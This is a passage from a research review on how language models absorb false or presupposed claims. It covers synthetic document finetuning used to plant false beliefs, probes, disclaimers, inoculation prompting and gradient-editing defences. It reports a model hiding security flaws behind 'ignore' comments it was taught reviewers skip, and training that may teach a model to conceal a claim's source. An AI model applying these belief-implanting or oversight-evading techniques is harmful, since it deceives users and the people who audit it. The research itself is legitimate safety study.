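A model might also learn about unstated commitments from how people continue their texts. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) made a version of this idea precise in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They asked whether a model that predicted text perfectly, and had access to nothing else, would contain enough information to tell which sentences follow from which.

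Their simplest case assumes that writers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that a third of writers think cakes are baked at 350°F, a third at 425°F and a third at 450°F, and that the language has only three sentences:

- x: "Cakes are baked at 450°F."
- y: "Cakes are baked above 400°F."
- z: "Cakes are baked above 300°F."

Only the 450°F writers can say x, and they choose among all three sentences, so x followed by x and x followed by y each have a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. The 425°F writers can say y but not x, so y followed by y has a probability of about 0.12, and y followed by x only 0.04. Merrill and colleagues proved that, in general, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). If some writers could believe x without believing y, y would follow x less often than x follows itself.

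Real writers do not pick true sentences at random. The fuller version of the argument assumes cooperative speakers, who try to be informative and brief. A speaker with beliefs w produces a text z with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z)),

where I is the information that the text gives a listener, c is the cost of producing it, and α sets how much information counts. Such speakers avoid telling people what they have just been told. In this case x entails y exactly when

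p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

with $ marking the end of a text. Put roughly, y is as pointless after x as it would be after y itself.

The theorem concerns an ideal model. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting them in a real corpus would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require ten million times as many. A model that generalises from similar sentences might need fewer, and simple models trained on an artificial language with seven sentences separated entailed pairs from others. But the test depends on the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row, and such repetition is so rare in real text that training does little to improve a model's estimate of that probability.

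Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including Llama 2 70B, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* It detected entailment better than chance on general collections of sentence pairs, and generally worked better with better models. But the theory predicted that models would give entailed sentences lower probabilities, and these models gave them higher ones, probably because people repeat themselves. In samples of books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, usually because the writer was repeating a point or drawing a conclusion. Perfectly cooperative speakers would do this perhaps once in 100,000 sentences.

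The two papers deal with entailment in general, so they do not show that text carries separate traces of presupposition, though it plausibly does. Someone who has written that beginners "realise" that cakes are baked at 450°F will go on to write as if that were true, whereas someone who has written that beginners "suspect" it may well correct them in the next sentence. The order of claims should also leave a trace, because writers often state a claim and presuppose it later but rarely presuppose a claim and then announce it as news. Learning both patterns would help a model predict text, and the evidence that models treat "thinks" as a hint of a false belief suggests that they learn at least some patterns of this kind. A model could learn from such patterns what a writer takes for granted, but that does not settle whether the model takes it for granted too.

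### Inferring a background that no text states

Finetuned models can sometimes work out a claim that appears in none of their training texts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which Treutlein and colleagues finetuned models on pieces of evidence about a hidden concept. No single piece fully identified the concept, but the models learned it and used it in quite different tasks. In other experiments, models that had learned to choose the risky option in a series of decisions could describe themselves as risky, although the training examples contained only the choices. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes both results as inductive, because the model finds a pattern that its training examples have in common.

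The baking-paper sentence is evidence of this sort. It indicates that cakes bake above 425°F. A second text might mention that an oven that reaches at most 475°F is hot enough for cakes, and a third that cakes and a certain kind of bread can share an oven at 450°F. A model that combined them would infer that cakes bake at 450°F without having read a sentence that states it. Presuppositions in the linguist's sense are an easier case, because the sentence containing the trigger normally also contains all or most of the claim.

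Text can also leave a whole worldview unstated. Books from the 1900s, for example, rarely mention that the Second World War has not happened. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports finetuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A classifier that dates prose by its style then placed the model's writing in almost the same period as genuine text. The paper cautions that this test is not very sensitive, and that human readers or larger models might still notice anachronisms. A model could also write in the style of 1910 without assuming that the year is 1910. Testing for that assumption would require a task that depends on the date without mentioning it, such as planning the fastest journey from London to New York.

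## How firmly do documents that assume a false claim implant it?

Most of the facts in those experiments were new to the models, so training had nothing to overwrite. But a model trained on thousands of recipes has already learned what temperature to bake cakes at. To replace that with a false temperature, such as 450°F, researchers use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat the false temperature as correct. Safety researchers developed the method to control what a model believes about its own situation, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. SDF also provides the best evidence so far on how firmly a model takes up a false claim from text that assumes it.

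### How SDF works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure, and Stewart Slocum and colleagues refined it in *Believe It or Not*. For the cake claim, the refined version works as follows:

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which bakers use 450°F, including reasons and consequences. This text is known as the universe context.
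2. Break it down into key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, and then ideas for particular documents of each type.
4. Have the model write the documents, which average about 500 tokens.
5. Have the model criticise and revise each one, removing leftovers such as "[Name Here]" and anything that contradicts the universe context.
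6. Put a short tag at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
7. Finetune the target model to predict the text, as in pretraining, but leave the tag out of the loss.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, or about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

The tag and the web pages counter a finetuned model's tendency to raise the claim where it doesn't belong. The tag does this by giving the model a cue for when to produce text about the claim. Without them, a model trained on false reports about the drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. An ordinary settled claim is different, because people seldom mention it unless it is relevant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found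 that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject.

### Documents that both assert and presuppose

The procedure controls which claims about cakes appear in the documents, but not whether they are asserted or presupposed. In one synthetic conversation that Slocum and colleagues used for training, the assistant writes that "Professional bakers universally recognize 450°F as the definitive oven temperature". This presupposes that the temperature is correct and adds that every expert agrees. A later sentence begins "The 450°F standard", which presupposes that such a standard exists. The same reply states outright what 450°F does to the crust. If a model believes the claim after training on thousands of such texts, the belief could come from the assertions or the presuppositions.

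Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, came closer to separating the two. They had a model write documents that stated a claim explicitly, assumed it as background, mentioned it in passing, or elaborated on it with supporting detail. But they trained on all four types together and did not report results for each. Training one copy of a model on the documents that state the claim explicitly and another on the documents that assume it would come close to the missing experiment.

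SDF texts presuppose many details besides the main claim. One universe context, about stock traders who unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence, introduces an invented scientist with the words "Since Dr. Elena Marconi's groundbreaking 2018 research", which take for granted that she exists and did the research. When Slocum and colleagues asked the finetuned model to improve a trading algorithm, it based its plan on her 2018 research and on studies by an Oxford institute that was also invented. The model had therefore learned a background detail well enough to use it unprompted, though some of the 40,000 documents may have introduced Marconi more directly.

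### Testing 24 false claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four grades by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Grade | Example | Conflicting knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
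| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared SDF with two other methods. For one, prompting, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts designed to make the claim as convincing as possible, then used the most effective one.

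The other method, AlphaEdit, changes the model's weights directly, without training on documents. It treats a weight matrix as a store of paired keys and values. The key is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", and the edit changes the value linked to it from 350°F to 450°F. Each edit can express only a short statement of this form, so the researchers had to split every universe context into single-sentence claims.

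The tests covered generality, robustness and internal representation. The table applies the behavioural ones to the cake claim.

| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Generality | Consequence | Describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Generality | Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget |
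| Robustness | Warning | Answer after being told that recent finetuning taught the model something false |
| Robustness | Critique | Find the error in a text that recommends 450°F |
| Robustness | Debate | Defend 450°F for four turns against another model |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

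Prompting and SDF both did well on generality, except with some egregious claims. AlphaEdit did badly. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest, and making more edits for each claim did not reliably help.

False beliefs implanted by SDF held up better in the robustness tests than those introduced by prompting. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. The prompted model repeated this, but when asked to find the error in its answer, it gave the correct result, that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model defended the false result throughout a debate and invented reasons for the narrow margin. In general, warning SDF models that they had learned something false weakened the implanted beliefs only slightly.

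Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one answer about cakes, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers point out that reasoning training may not have taught models to question what they firmly believe.

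### What the probes found

Standard truth probes classified most claims implanted by prompting or SDF as true, and the facts those claims replaced as false. The prompted models gave up their claims under pressure, so passing this test does not show that a belief will last.

Slocum and colleagues therefore set a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not implanted. They then trained probes to recognise falsehoods on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed every SDF claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

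A probe can identify a false claim without detecting that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of the harder probes relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with things being normal. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have responded to that difference. Asking a finetuned model whether it had any surprising beliefs also often elicited the implanted claim.

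Writers do not usually express surprise at what they take for granted, but SDF documents seem to present the claim partly as news. Documents that only presupposed the claim might leave a fainter trace, and the model might then treat it more like ordinary knowledge, but nobody has tested this.

### Where SDF breaks down

SDF works least well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues saw the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they showed it descriptions of the true and false laws and asked which was more likely to be true. They also implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment. The model almost always recognised this claim as false when it compared true and false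 descriptions, but it sometimes added such comments when instructed to hide security flaws in code.

Results like these make it hard to say whether the model believes the claim. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a partial replication of this work, argues that models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs. So a false premise could guide a model's work even if the model would reject it on reflection. This matters for presupposed claims because presuppositions rarely prompt readers to consider whether they are true.

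The probabilities a model assigns to false answers before finetuning partly predict which false claims will be firmly implanted. Slocum and colleagues found that the probabilities Llama assigned explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests. Llama's own ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted success less well.

### Which features of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what made SDF work. Several of these experiments indicate what a comparison of presupposition with assertion would have to control for, though none of them makes that comparison.

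The researchers started with poor documents, which referred to the claim vaguely, sometimes contradicted it and contained unfilled placeholders. Claude then revised them, pursuing one aim at a time. Making the support for the claim clearer and more direct greatly strengthened the model's belief in it.

A text can be "direct" by spelling out a claim or by making it the main point. "Cakes need a properly hot oven" is vague, while "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F" gives the exact temperature without making it the main point. The experiment shows that vague references teach less than clear ones, which counts against hints more than against presuppositions.

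Another comparison suggests that making a claim the main point of a text is not enough to implant it firmly. The researchers generated plain explanatory passages that directly supported the claim and compared them with an equal number of tokens of ordinary SDF documents. The SDF documents worked better, even though they often had some other purpose. But they also varied more in format, so the result doesn't show that mentioning a claim in the background works better than stating it directly.

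Revising the poor documents to agree with the universe context helped about as clearly as making them more direct. A similar finding by Wang and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. They first reported that revision drastically strengthened beliefs, then discovered that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never seen the universe context. After they fixed the bug, revision brought only a modest benefit.

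Presupposition may make it easier to keep documents consistent. A writer who argues for baking cakes at 450°F is likely to mention the rival figure, as in "contrary to popular belief, 350°F is too cool", and every such sentence also trains the model to predict "350°F" in a text about cakes. A writer who takes 450°F for granted has no reason to mention 350°F. Documents that presuppose the claim could therefore implant it better just because they leave out the alternative. To rule out that explanation, an experiment would have to remove the rival figure from both sets of documents.

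Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. When asked, the original Llama model rated most of them as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Even labelling a document as false did not reliably prevent this.

The researchers also rewrote the finished documents to name well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or no authorities. All three versions implanted the belief equally well. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but those edits changed far more of the text.

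Endorsement by a famous institution made no apparent difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that presupposition works by suggesting that other people already accept the claim. If who accepts a claim strongly affected what models learn, the endorsement would probably have had some effect. However, all the documents in each set agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between sources. A small effect would also be hard to detect after training on 40,000 documents.

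To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More variety made little difference on direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on practical tasks, consequences and estimates. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with invented countries, where models trained on plain statements could repeat a fact but often could not reason with it.

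This result favours presupposed content more than any of the others. People often presuppose what is too obvious to state, so presupposed claims probably appear in more kinds of natural text than asserted ones, which may help models use them. But that advantage would come from the variety of texts, not from triggers such as "realise". To isolate the triggers' effect, researchers would need to use the same range of document types in both conditions.

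Implanted beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped implant egregious claims. By 10,000, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about the more plausible claims. An experiment on presupposition would therefore do better to use fewer documents, or to measure the belief at several points during training. With 40,000, both versions might implant the belief so fully that no difference between them would show.

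### Claims in the user's question

SDF also works with synthetic conversations in place of documents. When finetuning on conversations, developers normally mask the user's turns, meaning they calculate the loss only on the assistant's words. Slocum and colleagues found that masking weakened the implanted belief, but that training on both sides of the conversation worked as well as training on documents.

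The result matters because false presuppositions often come from users. Suppose a training conversation opens with "Why are cakes baked at 450°F?" and the assistant replies "High heat sets the crust before the centre dries out". If the loss covers both turns, training directly raises the probability of "450°F" after "cakes baked at". If the user's turn is masked from the loss, the model isn't trained to predict "450°F". The question still affects training, because the model predicts the reply with the question in context, but the training is in explaining a premise that someone else has supplied.

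Repeating the figure in the reply would not help much, because the model could copy it from the question. Ordinary chat finetuning may therefore teach a model to go along with a user's presupposition without teaching it the presupposed claim.

The experiment does not confirm this explanation. In Slocum and colleagues' example conversation, the user asks for reading on "critical temperature standards" and never mentions 450°F. Masking may have weakened the belief there simply because the model trained on less text about the subject. Researchers could test this with conversations that differ only in whether the claim appears in the question or the answer.

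### Training a model to accept whatever the prompt supplies

Sutradhar and Roger used masking to try to train a single model that would treat any claim in its prompt as true, since ordinary SDF needs a new round of finetuning for each set of claims. They put a false claim between special tags, followed it with a document written as if the claim were true, and calculated the loss only on the document. They did this with thousands of claims, then tested the model on claims that were not in the training data.

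The main measure, the belief rate, was the share of answers that relied on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. An answer containing "according to the facts provided" does not count, because it attributes the claim to the prompt instead of presenting it as the model's own knowledge. On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

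The trained model could therefore apply what it had learned from one set of false claims to another. In tests of consequences and rough estimates, it came close to models that had gone through separate SDF for each claim, except on claims about recent events. It was less robust than those models, however. In one test, a user objected twice and said that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The original model almost never maintained the claim, while the trained one did in 47% of conversations. Further training that rewarded answers for using the claim without mentioning the prompt raised this to 55%, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it may partly have taught the model to hide its source.

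They also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model, using a tool that translates activations into words. When the original model processed a false claim in the tags, words such as "wrong" and "false" appeared in its middle layers. These words almost disappeared in the trained model. However, before the reward stage, their frequency did not predict which claims the model would defend.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaved differently. It relied on the supplied claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. It had mostly learned to follow the tags. More capable models may be better at separating what the prompt assumes from what they know, but this result comes from a single model, and ordinary SDF worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones.

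### Effects on other beliefs

Implanting a false claim should also change how a model rates other claims that depend on it. If cakes need to be baked at 450°F, for example, bakeries should use more energy. One researcher tested this by finetuning small Llama 3 models on three of Wang and colleagues' false claims, then scoring those claims and related statements with a truth probe. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average score rose by 0.53 for the cake claims and by 0.27 for statements that they made more likely. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose by 0.38 for the cake claims but did not rise for the related statements. Only the false claim that the results of mathematics depend on location clearly affected the scores of related statements in the larger model.

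The same experiment suggested that training on false claims blurs a model's general distinction between truth and falsehood. Before finetuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score for simple true statements was 0.88 higher than for false ones. After training on the false claims, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged, but training on a set of maths problems reduced it to 0.75. Much of the effect may therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

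Training can shift a model's opinions, as well as its factual beliefs, beyond the topics it was trained on. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias.

Sutradhar and Roger found a side effect that may be more closely connected to presupposition. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including some they had invented for the test, such as a mineral called "orrenite". The original model gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real, while 25 models that had each gone through SDF on a single false claim gave them 34% on average. The models' confidence in real things hardly changed.

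SDF documents are full of invented researchers, institutes and studies, and mentioning "Marconi's research" presupposes that Marconi exists. Besides the claim the documents were meant to implant, thousands of such sentences may have taught the models a general habit of assuming that an unfamiliar name usually refers to something real. Slocum and colleagues' documents without named people or institutions could be used to test this. If the explanation is right, models trained on them should be less inclined to accept orrenite as real.

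## Does labelling a claim false or fictional keep a model from believing it?

SDF documents normally present a false claim, such as that cakes are baked at 450°F, as true. Adding a warning to each document that its content is untrue does little to stop a model from believing the claim. This is weaker evidence about presupposition than it first appears, although one might expect a model that learns little from an explicit warning to learn even less from the subtler difference between asserting a claim and presupposing it.

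### Documents with warnings

In some experiments for *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every training document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also specified which parts were false, and another labelled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked models whether these documents were trustworthy, they easily spotted the disclaimer and identified the content as false.

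Penman (2026) studied the same problem in *Epistemic Goggles*, building on work by Mayne and colleagues, who named it Negation Neglect. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues finetuned models on about 10,000 documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In some, Reddit users argue about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Each document had strongly worded text before and after it stating that the events were fictional. One 66-word warning calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". The models still came to believe that Sheeran had won.

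Penman finetuned Qwen3-8B to compare the effects of documents with and without warnings. For each of the two document sets from Mayne and colleagues, the model trained for 656 steps on about 10,000 documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. For the other two sets, Penman finetuned the model separately on each invented subject for 20 steps, using a paragraph and five paraphrases of it. The test questions carried no warnings. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model treated the content as false or fictional.

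| Set | Invented content | Trained without warnings | Trained with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22 ± 7 | 22 ± 3 |
| Dentist | A dentist in Portland | 30 ± 20 | 0 ± 0 |
| Novelists | 24 novelists | 1 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 |
| Mixed | 50 subjects from 50 fields | 7 ± 2 | 12 ± 2 |
| Average | | 15 | 9 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals from runs that presented the documents in different orders. Only the Mixed set showed a clear improvement with warnings, and it was small. The higher average without warnings comes entirely from the Dentist set, where results varied widely between runs, so it is poor evidence that warnings backfire.

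The scoring counted an answer as belief even if it only added details that fitted the claim, such as opening hours for the dentist's practice. A question about opening hours presupposes that the practice exists, and models often go along with presuppositions that they would reject if asked directly, so some of these answers may show compliance rather than belief. Still, training clearly had some effect, because on the two long runs the model's answers started out neutral and drifted towards belief as it trained on more documents, with or without warnings.

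Models can handle negation itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that Qwen3 base models judged negated statements perfectly, before any training as assistants. Penman likewise notes that models have no trouble following a warning when it appears in their context. However, they fail to carry the warning over into what they learn.

Retracted research offers a parallel outside the laboratory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles that journals had retracted well before the models' training data ended. The models described between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. In a separate collection, three articles had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and given the full texts, the models detected this label in eight of nine cases. The parallel is loose because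 retraction notices often appear apart from the article, and many copies of an article carry no notice. The models also often replied only that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, so their answers may understate what they had learned about the retractions.

### Why warnings might fail

Suppose a document warns that its content is false and then states that cakes are baked at 450°F. The loss on the temperature is

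−ln p("450°F" | the warning and the text so far).

Training can reduce this loss by making "450°F" more probable after "cakes are baked at" either in any text or only in documents that carry the warning, which leaves "350°F" the likely answer elsewhere. Both changes fit the training documents equally well, but they lead to different answers when a user asks about cakes without any warning, and the loss doesn't measure that case.

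Penman gives two possible reasons why finetuning ends up with the general change. The first, offered only as a suggestion, is that the warning makes up a small share of the words. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two warnings of 66 words each would be more than a quarter as long as a 500-token document. Warnings of that length would take up even more of the single-paragraph documents in the Novelists and Mixed sets, yet the model still called the content fictional only 1% of the time for Novelists and 12% for Mixed.

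The other reason is that finetuning is biased towards representing claims as true, a finding Penman attributes to Mayne and colleagues. A set of weights that reflects the warning exists, but it is unstable, and further finetuning eventually moves the model away from it. This would explain why a model can learn to predict a warning without connecting it to the claim.

### Prompts that do change what a model learns

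Framing text sometimes works. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

Finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues largely prevented this with a prompt that described the model as malicious, and also with one that said its code often had subtle errors. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not work, which suggests that the effect depended on the prompt's meaning.

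Their explanation is that the prompt makes the habit less surprising. If a model has just read that it always speaks Spanish, it already gives Spanish words a high probability, so training has little loss left to reduce. By contrast, a warning that a document is false may lead the model to expect a wrong baking temperature, but not 450°F in particular, so "450°F" remains surprising and training still pushes hard towards it. The same reasoning may explain why, in another result that Penman attributes to Mayne and colleagues, models trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted it almost as often as models trained on the same examples without labels.

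Instructing models to pretend that a factual claim is true has also kept them from believing it. Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on conversations that began with a false account, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed this text for testing, the models did not believe the account. The researchers suggest that the finetuning changed how the models play a role, not how they answer truthfully. The instruction also gave the models the claims in advance, which may have contributed by making the claims less surprising. But the longer disclaimers on documents also summarised the false account and did not have the same effect. An instruction to pretend worked only partly when the researchers placed it at the top of documents, so the format mattered too.

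### Editing the gradient instead of the text

Penman's remedy leaves the documents without warnings and changes how the model learns from them. It uses a module called Goggles, a set of small networks that alter the gradient, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. The original weights, W₀, stay fixed, and finetuning adjusts two small matrices, A and B, attached to each of the layers it adapts. A layer that receives input x then produces

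W₀x + BAx.

For each batch of documents, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the usual gradient, g, which would make the text more probable.
2. For every token, give the module the layer's input, the gradient at its output and the current contribution of A and B.
3. Use the module to calculate a correction, r.
4. Update A and B with g + r instead of g.

When finetuning ends, the developer removes the module and keeps the trained matrices.

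The module has to learn which corrections make a model treat content as fictional. For this, Penman generated about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 subjects and added four further sets from Mayne and colleagues. Qwen3-8B then answered questions about them with a prompt that called the content fictional and supplied the real facts. These answers served as targets. Penman repeatedly finetuned new copies of A and B through the module, without showing them that prompt, and adjusted the module to reduce

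L = KL(claims) + KL(unrelated questions).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each token in an answer, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible tokens, where p is the finetuned model's probability and q is the target's. The term for claims rewards answers that treat the documents as fiction, while the term for unrelated questions penalises changes to the model's other answers.

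Training one module took about 12 hours on 16 H100 processors. A developer can use the module on new documents, but must train a new one for a different base model, finetuning set-up or frame. Penman also trained a version that attributes the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table again gives the percentage of answers that treated the content as false or fictional.

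| Method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module, fiction version | 94 ± 3 | 76 ± 1 | 89 ± 6 | 94 ± 3 |
| Module, safety-test version | 99 ± 1 | 90 ± 1 | 93 ± 4 | 98 ± 2 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |

Penman's headline figure of about 91% seems to combine both versions of the module. The fiction version alone averages 88%. Neither version noticeably reduced the model's scores on two general benchmarks, and the fiction version barely affected its knowledge of real facts related to the invented subjects. Models trained with the safety-test version never mentioned the test when answering neutral questions.

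In-context distillation, the strongest baseline, finetunes the model on the documents while pushing its answers towards those of a copy told in its prompt that the documents are fictional. It did at least as well as the fiction version on both sets where Penman tried it. However, it needs new questions and target answers for every subject, and covering the other 74 would have taken about 1,000 questions. The module's advantage is that it can be reused across subjects.

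The results come from one researcher using one small model. The ± figures for the module come from varying the document order with a single trained module, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone retrained it. Some numbers differ within the paper. For example, an appendix gives 90% for the fiction version on Sheeran instead of 94%. Penman reports that the frame fails to take hold if the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, is lower than the one used to train the module. However, the long runs used a rate ten times lower than the short ones and still worked.

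Penman describes the frame as lasting through further finetuning that pushes the model back towards the claim. But in the long runs, the module stayed on for every document containing the claim and was bypassed only for ordinary text, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the model were later trained on the same claim without the module.

### From warnings to presuppositions

In the documents with warnings, the sentences between the warnings still treat the claim as true. For example, people who argue about the cost of Sheeran's training facility presuppose that he has one. The warnings usually don't outweigh the hundreds of words that assert or presuppose the claim. This result could come from a model that is very sensitive to framing within a sentence or from one that ignores framing altogether.

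A trigger such as "realise" is also much closer to the claim than a warning at the top of the page. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, a small model's recall of a fact depended on the last few words before the answer. If learning works in a similar way, nearby words could affect what a model learns even when distant ones do not. *It's All Training* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes small models trained on synthetic texts that mark individual claims as confident or uncertain. Three of the four models were less accurate when their written reasoning contained mostly markers of uncertainty, so those three had learned to use the markers meaningfully. This does not show that, during training, they gave less weight to claims marked as uncertain.

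If finetuning has a general bias towards treating claims as true, a model would probably come to believe the cake claim whether it was asserted or presupposed. Presupposition could then affect only how quickly or firmly the model came to believe it. An experiment on warnings cannot detect that difference, because it tests whether a model can learn that a claim is false.

A more informative test would put the warning inside the sentence, comparing documents that use "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F" with documents that use "Most beginners wrongly believe that cakes are baked at 450°F". If models learned the claim equally well from both, even framing right next to the claim would seem to have little effect. If "wrongly believe" kept the model from believing the claim, the failure of warnings would have more to do with their placement, and a trigger such as "realise" might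 matter after all. Mayne and colleagues' dataset includes documents with negations inserted into the text, but Penman used only the versions without them and does not report how well the negations work.

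## Do models learn which kinds of text to believe?

Finetuned models mostly fail to learn from a warning that a text is false. They might still learn, over many examples, that some kinds of text are more reliable than others. If claims that follow "realise" or "of course" usually agree with the rest of a model's training text, the model could start to learn more from sentences with those words. Two studies from 2024 found that models can learn to favour text with a particular label or style. Both used models that are now old, and neither tested presupposition triggers or consensus markers.

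### Random tags as signs of reliability

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) used random six-character strings as tags so that the tags would mean nothing to the model beforehand. Each tag introduced a "definition" that linked an invented alias to a famous person. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" might be a definition with the tag "qwerty" and the alias "xyz". The data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each on subjects such as occupation and nationality. The questions referred to each person only by alias, as in "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen".

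The researchers finetuned a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages, then tested it:

1. The model read definitions and answered questions as separate documents. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named. If it had the unreliable tag, they never did. A definition might say that "abc" was Socrates, for instance, while an answer placed "abc" in the United Kingdom.
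2. The model read definitions of new aliases, with no questions. Some had the reliable tag, some the unreliable tag, and some a tag that the model had never seen.
3. The researchers asked questions about the new aliases and counted how often the model's answer fitted the person in the definition.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases that had the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, each with new random tags. It was larger when the researchers asked directly, "What is the name of xyz?" Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

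This did not show up in the training loss on the definitions, which was essentially the same for every tag within each stage. A model could therefore learn different amounts from asserted and presupposed words, even though the loss formula is the same for both.

The effect depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags unrelated to accuracy, the tags had no effect. When the tags were right for 95% of the people, the model relied on them too much. It absorbed the few wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than the few correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training data supported the correct ones. A phrase that usually accompanies true claims might therefore make a model more likely to absorb an occasional false one.

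Larger models showed a stronger effect. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters. This may be partly because the task requires knowledge that small models lack, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. In a number puzzle that required no outside knowledge, a much smaller model trained from scratch also showed a weak effect. Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models showed the effect too, but on a harder set of questions about books and films, only the largest GPT-Neo model did.

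When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model for the names behind the new aliases, it did better on definitions with the unseen tag than on those with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain it. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag, but that would not explain why the unseen tag did better than the reliable one. The reliable tag did better when the researchers combined the data from both stages into a single round of training.

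### Why the tags might work

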